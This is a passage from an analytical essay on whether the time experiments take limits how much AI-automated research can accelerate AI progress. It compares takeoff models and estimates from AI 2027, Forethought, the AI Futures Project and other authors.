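Kokotajlo and Lifland took experiments into account when they estimated the multipliers. They expected superhuman coders to make coding about 100 times faster, after which waiting for experiments would be one of the new bottlenecks. Their multiplier of 5 comes mostly from using the faster coding to get more out of each run. The coders would check every experiment for bugs, stop hopeless runs early, and move work to smaller models.

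The largest single gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from giving the chips to one project at a time. Today, they reason, a team that got all of a company's chips instead of a fifth would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could go five times as fast. This works if the team can spread each run over more chips or run more experiments at once, but not if the project is a chain of runs that are already as short as they can be.

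They based the multiplier of 25 mainly on surveys. Someone who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of her own time. From informal polls about working with less computing power, they estimated that this would cut her progress per hour to 22% of its usual rate, making her about seven times as fast overall. They raised this figure to account for more workers and better average skill, and lowered it for a lack of diversity among the copies, which gave 26. A calculation based on the Forethought interviews gave 24. A third method, which multiplied separate guesses for each kind of improvement, gave 417, and they set it aside because it felt too high.

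But losing chips is different from thinking faster. Suppose a researcher has 30 seven-day runs going at once. If she loses all but a thirtieth of her chips, she can still get one result in seven days. If she thinks 30 times faster, she keeps all 30 runs, but each one seems to her to take seven months. A poll about having fewer chips is therefore better evidence about throughput than about latency.

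The rise from 25 to 2,000 comes from better judgement. People whom Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed at leading companies thought that research would go about 3.25 times as fast if everyone chose experiments as well as the best researcher instead of the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as two such gaps above the best human, which multiplies 25 by about ten. They then extrapolate further to reach 2,000.

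This was also their answer to Amdahl's law. Even if running experiments takes half of the research time and never gets faster, choosing experiments much better can more than double the pace of progress, because each experiment is worth more. Newman objected that research is not simply the product of good choices and fast execution, and that the ability to choose well will probably come late.

When experiments run for seven days of the 14-day cycle, instant thinking makes the cycle only twice as fast, so the rest of the multiplier has to come from more progress per run. If better software also cut the run to a tenth of its length, or about 17 hours, the cycle would be 20 times as fast.

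| Progress multiplier | Progress needed per run, if a run takes 7 days | If a run takes 17 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 times today's | No increase |
| 25 | 12.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 250 | 125 times | 12.5 times |
| 2,000 | 1,000 times | 100 times |

A multiplier of 5 is plausible on these figures. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research taste, the best model was already 2.3 times as fast as human experts with the same chips, though on small, well-defined problems. The multiplier of 2,000 requires judgement about as good as Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for the limit of intelligence, which is at least 1,000 times better than the best people's. They base that guess on seeing no levelling-off among top researchers, which is weak evidence for so large an extrapolation.

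### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post from May 2025, considers the harm from having slower researchers, which may be easier to imagine than the benefit of having faster ones. It compares three imaginary companies that each use the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
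| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company after fast hiring | Like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. SlowCorp's staff think 50 times more slowly than people do, so they get through about a week's worth of thinking in a year. The post estimates that NormalCorp, which has ordinary human staff, would need at most about a tenth of a year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in a full one. If losing that much labour makes a company ten times slower, gaining at least as much should make it roughly ten times faster or more, and the post's best guess is about 20 times. Someone who expects automation to help little would have to explain why SlowCorp would do almost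 as well as NormalCorp.

The comparison sets aside how long experiments take. Taken literally, it would let AutomatedCorp spend five years training a model on 50,000 chips. In reality, AutomatedCorp would have to do the same training in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the work can be split across that many. The post tells readers to ignore this advantage and any trouble SlowCorp would have fitting its runs into a week. So the post's guess of 20 does not show whether the length of runs limits research.

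A reply to one commenter suggests putting the waiting back by changing the speed of the chips. SlowCorp gets chips that are 50 times faster and AutomatedCorp gets chips that are 50 times slower, with the number of chips adjusted so that total computation stays the same. A run that takes NormalCorp a week then takes SlowCorp under three and a half hours and AutomatedCorp nearly a year. Each company can do at most 52 such runs in sequence, and they differ only in how much their staff can think and code between results.

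With this change, the two comparisons look much less alike. SlowCorp's staff would hardly have time to write the next experiment before the chips were free, so they would waste most of their 52 chances. AutomatedCorp's staff would have a year to study each result, but after a few months they might have learned nearly everything they could from it. They would still gain a lot from short experiments, because a five-minute run would feel like about four hours and they could do many between the long ones. How much AutomatedCorp gains therefore depends on how far short runs can replace long ones.

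### Could slower researchers hurt more than faster ones help?

The post discusses several other reasons the two comparisons might differ. People in large teams get in each other's way, so the post gives SlowCorp only a fifth of NormalCorp's staff but AutomatedCorp 50 times as many. People also need time to get started, which makes a single week especially unproductive. And a few brilliant researchers may matter more than raising everyone else to their level.

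A more basic objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, so adding much more of one alone would help little. A farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. According to the post, however, AI researchers have not stayed near that balance. Computing power for research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet and 2025, and researchers kept finding uses for it.

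The post also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. By the same argument about balance, they would wrongly expect little benefit from thinking at human speed. The post argues that, unless there is evidence that human researchers are near a limit, we should expect the next increase in speed to help about as much as the increase from alien to human speed. This is a good reason not to assume a limit at exactly human speed, but it doesn't rule out one slightly above it.

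One commenter thinks the SlowCorp comparison exaggerates SlowCorp's disadvantage. With 625,000 chips per researcher, SlowCorp would do very badly if it suddenly had to operate in today's industry, because today's methods were developed for far fewer chips per person. But if researchers had always been this scarce, they would have built training methods that finish in a day and automated most routine comparisons. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but it is hard to say by how much. If its disadvantage is smaller than it first seems, the comparison also implies a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

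### The supply of near-frontier experiments

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Tom Davidson of Forethought questions what the history of computing power shows. He considers the possibility that progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest training runs. If an experiment is useful only when it takes at least 1% as much computation as a frontier run, a company with enough computing power for ten frontier runs a year can do at most 1,000 useful experiments in that time. If its computing power and the size of a frontier run both grow tenfold, the limit is still 1,000.

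Total computing power has grown greatly, but Davidson guesses that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has fallen slightly over the past decade. If so, researchers have never had the chance to show that they could make progress with far fewer of these experiments per person.

Companies still use the transformer and mixture-of-experts designs, which people developed at much smaller scales. This counts against the objection that only near-frontier experiments matter, because most past discoveries would then be useless for today's models. A commenter replies that old gains can last even if each new one needs a bigger experiment. A company could also lower its own frontier by planning its next model for 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^28, which would let it run 1,000 times as many near-frontier experiments. It would give up the benefit of the extra training computation, estimated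 in the discussion at a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Davidson agrees that this might be worth doing if progress at the smaller scale were fast enough.

He also finds the slow aliens hard to reconcile with his objection. If near-frontier experiments were the only scarce input, aliens who think far more slowly than people would have more computing power than they could use. But they could use the surplus to search automatically through many designs. He therefore doubts that the objection holds in its strict form, and thinks it is unlikely to matter much before research goes ten times faster.

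There is little evidence on how well research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu estimated this for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and their answer depended almost entirely on which experiments they counted. In their main model, the two replaced each other easily. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour could hardly make up for missing computing power at all.

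A shortage of chips for near-frontier experiments limits throughput. Davidson separately mentions a latency limit and points out that growth in computing power is not evidence against it. He expects this limit to apply to some extent but doubts that it would prevent a tenfold speed-up, since researchers could still improve and shorten their experiments.

### Gustafson's law

A further reply to Newman is that faster researchers would not do the same work in less time. Gustafson made this point about parallel computers, and his formula for the speed-up is

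S = s + (1 − s) × N

N is the number of processors, and s is the share of its time that the parallel machine spends on serial work. With s = 0.8% and N = 1,024, the speed-up is 1,016, the lowest of the three he reported. Amdahl's law with the same 0.8% would give only about 112. Both formulas are correct, but the serial share in Amdahl's law is for a single processor, which would spend less than a thousandth of a percent of its time on the serial part of the same enlarged job.

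A researcher whose 14-day cycle consists of seven days of thought and a seven-day run can make the same choice. If she thinks 30 times faster, she can finish the same cycle in 7.23 days, or she can still think for seven days and do 210 days' worth of preparation for each run. By Gustafson's measure, the second option lets her do 15.5 times as much work in the same 14 days.

But progress may grow more slowly than work. If each doubling of preparation makes an experiment 10% more informative, 30 times as much preparation makes it only 1.6 times as informative. She would do better to finish sooner, which gives a speed-up of 1.94. At 20% per doubling, her experiments would be 2.4 times as informative, and the extra preparation would be worthwhile. One commenter on the slow corporations thinks that the benefit of thinking longer about an experiment diminishes quickly. If so, Gustafson's law helps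 researchers much less than it helped people simulating beams and waves, who always had a use for a finer grid.

Researchers can change the task more radically by choosing questions that short experiments can answer. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* compares this to flight. Evolution took millions of years to produce birds, but people built aeroplanes much faster because they ignored every method that takes that long. Fast AI researchers might likewise avoid any method that needs months of training and look for discoveries they can make with small models. Newman replies that such discoveries may improve some abilities and miss others that matter just as much.

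### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Newman's original argument holds only while AI systems cannot do some necessary task, so it applies mainly before full automation. After that, the speed-up has a low ceiling only if research depends on long runs that researchers can neither replace with short ones nor make much more informative. The case for very high multipliers requires that short runs answer most questions and that judgement keeps improving far beyond the human range.

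Much of the evidence people cite fits both views. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which Newman and Greenblatt helped write, reports on a workshop about automated research. Participants who expected fast progress saw the growing share of automated tasks as the start of an acceleration. Sceptics thought companies were automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and would soon run out of them. If people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do, that would support the sceptics' view, but only until AI learns to do that work too.

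A survey by METR (2025) with the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed for any two-year period before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Assuming that AI systems had outdone human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, so both still thought a tripling was unlikely. Success on such projects would show that AI can do the work, but not how much faster research would go.

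Companies could check how often methods that perform best in small experiments also perform best near the frontier. A high rate would weaken Davidson's objection, and a rate that fell as models grew would support it. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose giving research teams random computing budgets, which would show how well labour can substitute for computing power.

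Random budgets would mainly test the throughput limit. To test latency, a company could give two groups of AI agents the same chips and tasks but deliver one group's results late, while that group's chips kept running other experiments. If the delayed agents did almost as well by preparing better experiments or starting several at once, long runs would only weakly limit fast researchers. If their progress fell in proportion to the number of results they could see in sequence, Amdahl's law would be a good guide for that kind of research.

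## How takeoff models represent serial speed, parallel labour and experiment time

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI improves once AI does much of the research. Many of them adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. In its simplest form, it is

Ṡ = R × S^(1 − β)

S is the level of software, or how much AI performance a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Ṡ is the rate at which S rises, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Automated research creates a feedback loop, because better software provides more AI labour, which raises R.

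The equation sets no minimum time for an improvement, so software can double in a month, a day or a minute if R is large enough. Whether waiting for experiments slows progress therefore depends on how the modeller calculates R from the number of researchers, their speed and their chips.

### The parallel penalty

Two researchers working at the same time usually achieve less than one who thinks twice as fast, because they duplicate work and wait for each other. Many models therefore treat N parallel researchers as producing N^λ times the output of one, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no penalty for working in parallel. At λ = 0.5, doubling one researcher's output takes either four researchers or one who thinks twice as fast.

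With λ = 0.5, 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast as a person provide 30 × √30, or about 164, units of serial labour. One unit is one person working at human speed. It would take 900 people to match one of these copies.

Under this formula, enough extra researchers can replace any amount of speed, which is not true of work on a critical path. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, crediting Trammell, that a growing population of AI researchers would divide up the most divisible work first. Each additional researcher would then be left with work that is harder to divide, so λ would fall as the population grew.

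There is little evidence about the value of λ. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 15 AI workers improved a chip program 6.6 times as fast as one worker, with the same final result. That speedup corresponds to λ = 0.7, but it came from a small team on a task with automatic scoring. Extrapolating to the 20 million researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate gives about 130,000 units of serial labour if λ = 0.7 and about 4,500 if λ = 0.5.

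### Combining labour with computing power

Research effort also depends on chips for experiments. A common way to combine the two is the constant-elasticity formula

R = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute, L is serial labour, and both equal 1 at the start. The weight α sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa used for code and other work. If ρ is negative, increasing one input has limited effect unless the other also increases.

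When ρ is negative, the term L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows, and R approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). For equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. At ρ = −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the share of the work that cannot be sped up.

| Serial labour | ρ = −1 (Amdahl's law) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.155 | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
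| 164 times | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 31.6 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 23.6 | 42.7 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | 88 | Unlimited |

With ten times as much labour, the values in the last three columns differ by less than 15%. A modeller therefore can't use data on today's moderate gains from AI to determine whether the eventual ceiling is 32, 88 or infinite.

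All these ceilings are throughput limits, because C measures computing power, not time. Doubling both inputs doubles R, even if the extra chips don't shorten any single run.

Kwa quotes a simple rule of the Cobb-Douglas kind from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means serial labour. With the same chips, 164 units of it make research about 16.5 times as fast. By the same rule, the researcher uplift of 2.83 that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.52. If compute also grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.52, research would go 5.1 times as fast.

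The rule doesn't specify how a 16.5-fold speed-up would happen. The 14-day research cycle, including its seven-day run, could shrink to about 20 hours. If the run still took seven days, each run would have to produce more than eight times as much progress as before.

### Davidson's models

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) presented an early takeoff model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI can do a larger share of them as effective compute (training computation multiplied by software efficiency) grows. That share, the computing power for AI workers and the computing power for experiments together determine research effort. An important input is the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. In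 this description, experiments use computing power but have no duration.

While people still have to do some of the tasks, they limit research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the ceiling. If AI does a share a of the tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research capacity by at most

1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, equal to 1/(1 − ρ), is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 100. A factor of ten comes from the automated tasks no longer taking any effort, and another factor of ten from everybody moving to the remaining tenth. The second factor isn't available for a training run that is already as short as it can be, because freed-up staff cannot help it along.

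Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a narrower model for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Like the Forethought interviews, it starts with 30 copies of each researcher, each working 30 times as fast, but it keeps the number of chips constant. It combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.5 each, and sets λ, the penalty parameter for parallel labour, to 0.6. The thirtyfold speed then multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and the thirtyfold headcount multiplies it by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, for an initial speed-up of 15. This is close to the result of Greenblatt's rule because the model's milder penalty on parallel labour offsets its smaller exponent on labour.

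Davidson and Houlden also used other methods:

| Method | Initial speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Forethought interviews, direct question | 10 |
| Forethought interviews, separate sources of speed-up combined | 28 |
| AI 2027's polls about working with fewer chips | 21 |
| Cobb-Douglas function | 15 |

They settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements by then. Waiting for experiments affects this range indirectly, because the interviewees presumably allowed for it in their guesses.

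After the initial jump, the basic model no longer accounts for waiting. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − 0.5λ) times as long as the one before, which is 3.4% less time when β = 0.25 and λ = 0.6. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median speed-up the next doubling takes about 11 days. If returns stayed this good, infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 months. The model prevents this by setting a limit on how good software can get, 6 to 16 tenfold improvements away, and by making returns worsen as software approaches it.

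The model treats speed and headcount separately in its initial estimate, but in the later feedback loop it converts gains in speed and intelligence into an equivalent number of extra parallel copies.

A software doubling time of 11 days is much shorter than a frontier training run. In one variant of the model, companies retrain their AI from scratch and use part of each software gain to make the training runs faster. Forethought reports that its broad conclusions still hold with this change. It estimates a probability of about 60% that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress within a year, and about 20% that it would make more than ten years' worth.

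*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the economy, where higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The paper finds that this result still holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That finding applies more to bottlenecks from tasks that AI cannot do yet than to delays from the length of training runs.

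### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced AI 2027's separate guesses with a single model. The model covers progress from today's AI to an "automated coder" that can replace a project's whole coding staff, then to an AI as good as the best human researchers, and finally to superintelligence.

To calculate research effort, the model first combines labour on different coding tasks using ρ = −2, so tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest. It then raises total coding labour to the power λ, about 0.5, to get serial labour. It raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so doubling the compute multiplies its contribution by 1.57. The model combines these two quantities using ρ of about −0.155 to get experiment throughput, which it then multiplies by research taste.

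The formula has no separate term for thinking speed. AI coders enter as computing power multiplied by their efficiency, and λ applies to the total. If 30 copies working at 30 times human speed entered as 900 units of labour, they would count as 30 units of serial labour, not 164. To get 164, the efficiency figure would have to make each of these coders equivalent to 900 ordinary coders.

A ρ of −0.155 makes labour and compute only slightly complementary, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.87. The ceiling of 88 in the table assumes equal weights, but the model allows others. Its developers instead directly estimated how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour. Their 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times faster, which includes almost every position in the dispute about Amdahl's law.

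Taste can raise research effort above this ceiling because it multiplies the throughput that the formula gives. The model assigns the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so the second makes 3.7 times as much progress with the same throughput. AI Futures Project expects better coding to matter less and less as experiment compute runs short. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improving taste alone is usually enough to make progress accelerate. Progress accelerates this way if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which has a 38% chance with Lifland's settings.

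The median simulation with those settings takes five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence, but Lifland's own median is two years. He expects a faster takeoff partly because companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer chips, a shift the model leaves out. The model's formula for throughput also omits the duration of an experiment, so Gould and Bostock had to add the 60-day wait they studied.

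### What a one-point gain in capability has to buy

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a narrower question. With no growth in chips or human staff, would each improvement in AI lead to a faster next improvement? They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

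- how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable
- how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient

In one takeoff model, AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. It is set to about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third is the effect of efficiency on the ECI. It is set to 6.5, meaning that 1% more efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. With these values, progress sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least roughly 15%. That much extra effort makes algorithms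 about 15% more efficient, which is enough to raise the ECI by another point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's effect on output has recently grown by about 9% for each point Claude's score rises. The gain in output from AI was close to zero in February 2025. Claude's score had risen by 16 points by the time Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, and the sixteenth root of four is about 1.09. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

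They also suggest estimating it by counting AI labour as K × C^γ, where K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability, and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. One ECI point is then worth 16% to 35% more copies. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the gain in research effort per point equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on K. Even at γ = 0.3, about half of all research spending would have to go on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No company publishes that share, though OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

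This approach doesn't separate speed from headcount, and the bottlenecks it considers are amounts of labour, computing power and data. Waiting for experiments would still affect the result. If experiments take as long as before, a fourfold gain in staff output raises the company's research effort by less than fourfold, and the true figure per point is below 9%. A good measurement of research effort would reflect this without a model of the wait, but it wouldn't show how the effect changes once AI researchers are 100 times faster.

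Cunningham and colleagues also describe temporary "growth spurts". If training a model requires two processes and AI reduces the computation needed for only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the computation and progress stalls. This is Amdahl's law applied to computation instead of time.

### Giving experiments a duration

*Pseudocode for the model* describes a draft simulation by Lifland and colleagues that follows individual experiments. The program creates 10,000 possible experiments, each with random durations for design, coding, running and analysis, and a random gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ten simulated research teams choose experiments and carry them out. As efficiency improves, AI speeds up design, coding and analysis by amounts the developers chose by hand, but only better monitoring can shorten the run.

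Each team can run at most three experiments at once. If each experiment takes seven days of work and a seven-day run, a team at human speed finishes about one a week, since it can prepare the next experiment during the current run. With instant thinking, it finishes three a week. After that, it can make faster progress only through better monitoring or by choosing experiments with larger gains. This result depends heavily on the limit of three, which the draft acknowledges should probably rise over time.

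The simulated teams also choose runs that promise the largest gain per week of their own work, ignoring how long each run takes. A sensible team would favour short runs once AI had made its own work almost instant, so the draft probably exaggerates how much long runs slow research down.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) instead builds the wait into the feedback loop. An improvement speeds up research only after a delay τ, the time it takes to develop, test and deploy the successor system. His "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. When this number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from cycle to cycle. However much research a company does, the effect can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle, which limits its growth rate to ln(reproduction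 number)/τ. This formula expresses Ord's point that a minimum time per round caps the growth rate.

Suppose the reproduction number is 1.5 and ordinary progress makes further improvements 10% harder each month. Solving Burtsev's equation gives these monthly growth rates for the effect of an improvement:

| Research throughput | Six-month delay | Three-month delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5% |
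| 10 times | 5.8% | 10.3% | 50% |
| 100 times | 6.6% | 13.1% | 500% |
| Unlimited | 6.8% | 13.5% | Unlimited |

With a six-month delay, raising throughput from 10 to 100 times normal adds less than one percentage point, while halving the delay adds more than four. At normal throughput, halving the delay adds less than one percentage point. Shortening the development cycle therefore becomes more valuable as research speeds up, just as shortening a run does in the 14-day cycle.

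Burtsev's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. His model allows the delay to vary over time but does not calculate how much a company would shorten it.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Trammell objects to the parallel penalty itself, because with λ = 0.5, doubling headcount always adds 41% to the pace of research, even when a company already has a billion AI researchers. In his model, more researchers add nothing beyond a certain number, because effective research input equals whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" for using them together. This technology includes anything that helps to divide, coordinate and recombine work, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of agents.

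He thinks raw inputs have usually been the scarcer of the two, so older data say little about the ceiling. Automating research could raise the ceiling a great deal at once, because AI copies can share code and records without years of training. But after that, raising it further is another research problem. The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

| Growth of parallelization technology | Result |
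|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The same explosion as in conventional models |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than technology overall | An explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough to keep ordinary exponential growth going | Possibly a higher growth rate, but no endless acceleration |

This undermines the usual evidence for an explosion. In conventional models, if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, that suggests the feedback loop could produce an explosion. In Trammell's model, this condition is necessary but not sufficient. The same problem applies to the return on research that Cunningham and colleagues, including Trammell, estimated from past growth rates.

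His model treats the time an experiment takes as one of the reasons for the ceiling, along with the difficulty of coordinating researchers, rather than as a separate quantity. The two problems need different remedies, since faster chips can shorten a chain of computations but do little to stop agents from duplicating each other's work.

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. This would show when additional agents start to duplicate work or interfere with each other, and whether better coordination tools move that point. The period must be fixed because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out. Zhang and colleagues instead fixed the total number of tokens, so their larger teams had less time, and they tested at most 15 workers. Trammell's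 experiment would mainly measure coordination if it used a task with five-minute runs. Measuring the effect of waiting would also require varying run length.

### What the models leave out

| Model | Speed and headcount | Experiments | Duration of an experiment or cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI workers take over tasks | Amount of compute | None described |
| Forethought, 2025 | Separate at first, then combined as copies | Fixed amount of compute | None in the basic model; faster runs in a variant |
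| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Combined, then raised to the power λ | Amount of compute | None in the throughput formula |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Combined in K × C^γ | Amount of compute | None in the main equations |
| *Pseudocode for the model* | Separate speed-up for each stage | Individual experiments | Only monitoring can shorten the run |
| Burtsev, 2026 | Combined in research throughput | Part of the development cycle | An explicit delay per cycle |
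| Trammell, 2026 | Total input with a ceiling | Part of the ceiling | Not separate |

The models that leave out run durations could still be roughly right if companies shorten their runs as fast as research accelerates. Sevilla and colleagues' formula for the best run length suggests that companies would want to do this. But of the models here, only Davidson and Houlden's variant has runs get shorter because progress is faster. A fuller model would let the company choose between long runs and short runs that provide less information.

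The models also mostly leave out approvals and safety tests. Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that nobody pauses to understand new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks, so their forecast describes what AI could do if companies skipped all such checks.

The effect of a delay also depends on which step it slows. Slow experiments delay the discovery of improvements, while slow retraining delays their use by the AI researchers. Suppose experiments deliver improvements as fast as before, but the AI researchers stay the same until a retrained successor is ready. Under Davidson and Houlden's median settings, ignoring their limit on software, software would double four times in the first 60 days instead of five or six. If the successor took 180 days, software would double eight times in that period instead of about 22. With the same initial eightfold speed-up, a two-month retraining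 cycle would therefore slow the explosion moderately, and a six-month cycle would remove most of it.
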